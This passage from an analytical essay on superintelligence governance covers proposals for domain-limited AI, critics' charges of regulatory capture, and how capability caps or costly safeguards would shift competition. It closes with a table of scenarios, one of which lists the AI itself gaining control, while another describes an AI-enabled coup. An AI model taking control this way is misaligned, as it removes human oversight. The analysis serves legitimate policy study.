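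In an article on interest.co.nz, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, proposes confining superintelligence to particular domains instead of building an "unbounded entity with total autonomy". A medical system of this kind might never meet the charter's definition of AGI, however good it was. The idea also suits Microsoft, which sells separate products to hospitals, offices and programmers.

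### Whom limits would favour

Critics disagree about whether AI developers want too few limits or limits that suit them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) reads OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) worries instead that a handful of companies are using fear to lock everyone else out. In *Freeze the Board*, the blogger Tursor (2026) argues that today's leaders want to halt competition just as smaller specialised models and cheaper training methods threaten their position.

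O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to developers presenting themselves as the only people who can keep the public safe from their own creations. OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, writes in a document quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* that a "small handful of companies" could hold power through superintelligence, and that spreading power widely would be much better. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning seeking rules that protect it from competitors.

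A strict limit on capability would hurt the leader most. If the leader reached the limit today and had to stay there for a year, a competitor three months behind would catch up, and for the remaining nine months customers could choose between nearly identical models. Prices would probably fall. Companies with existing customers, such as Microsoft, would do better than the developer that had spent the most on training.

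Costly safeguards would have the opposite effect. If each evaluation cost $100 million, Anthropic could pay for one with about half a day's revenue, but most start-ups could not afford one. Open-weight developers would have a further problem, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Above some threshold, a rule requiring reliable safeguards might amount to a ban on open weights, which would remove the cheapest competition that OpenAI and Anthropic face.

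The critics' suspicion is therefore reasonable for rules about safeguards but less so for a cap that applies to everyone. OpenAI's proposal contains both, and whom it favours depends on details OpenAI left out, especially who would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Event that starts the shift | Who gains control | Role of a public declaration | Early sign for or against |
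|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One developer automates AI research | A committee of executives and officials, or the AI itself | Comes late, when competitors are close | For: a developer's internal models pull steadily further ahead. Against: competitors keep matching each release within months |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Officials decide AI is too important for start-ups | The US government, perhaps with companies as contractors | Unnecessary | For: researchers move to secure government sites. Against: more voluntary accords |
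| Soft nationalisation | A series of security concerns | Agencies, while shareholders keep ownership | May speed up the next measure | For: Congress lets regulators block models. Against: the bills fail and reviews stay voluntary |
| Nationalisation after failure | Investors stop funding developers | The US government, as owner | Little, unless a false claim causes the collapse | For: a developer cannot pay for its computing. Against: successful share sales |
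| AI-enabled coup | AI replaces the people who could refuse orders | A chief executive, head of state or military leader | Would hinder a secret plot | For: a few people keep the best models to themselves. Against: independent audits and several military suppliers |
| Deterrence between states | One state appears close to dominance | No single state, if deterrence works | Could provoke an attack, even if false | For: sabotage of a large training run. Against: a state builds a decisive lead and nobody intervenes |
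| Agreed limits | Developers or governments accept a shared threshold | Whoever sets the threshold and judges the safeguards | None, if the limit uses measured capability | For: an outside body holds back a finished model. Against: developers raise the limit whenever they reach it |
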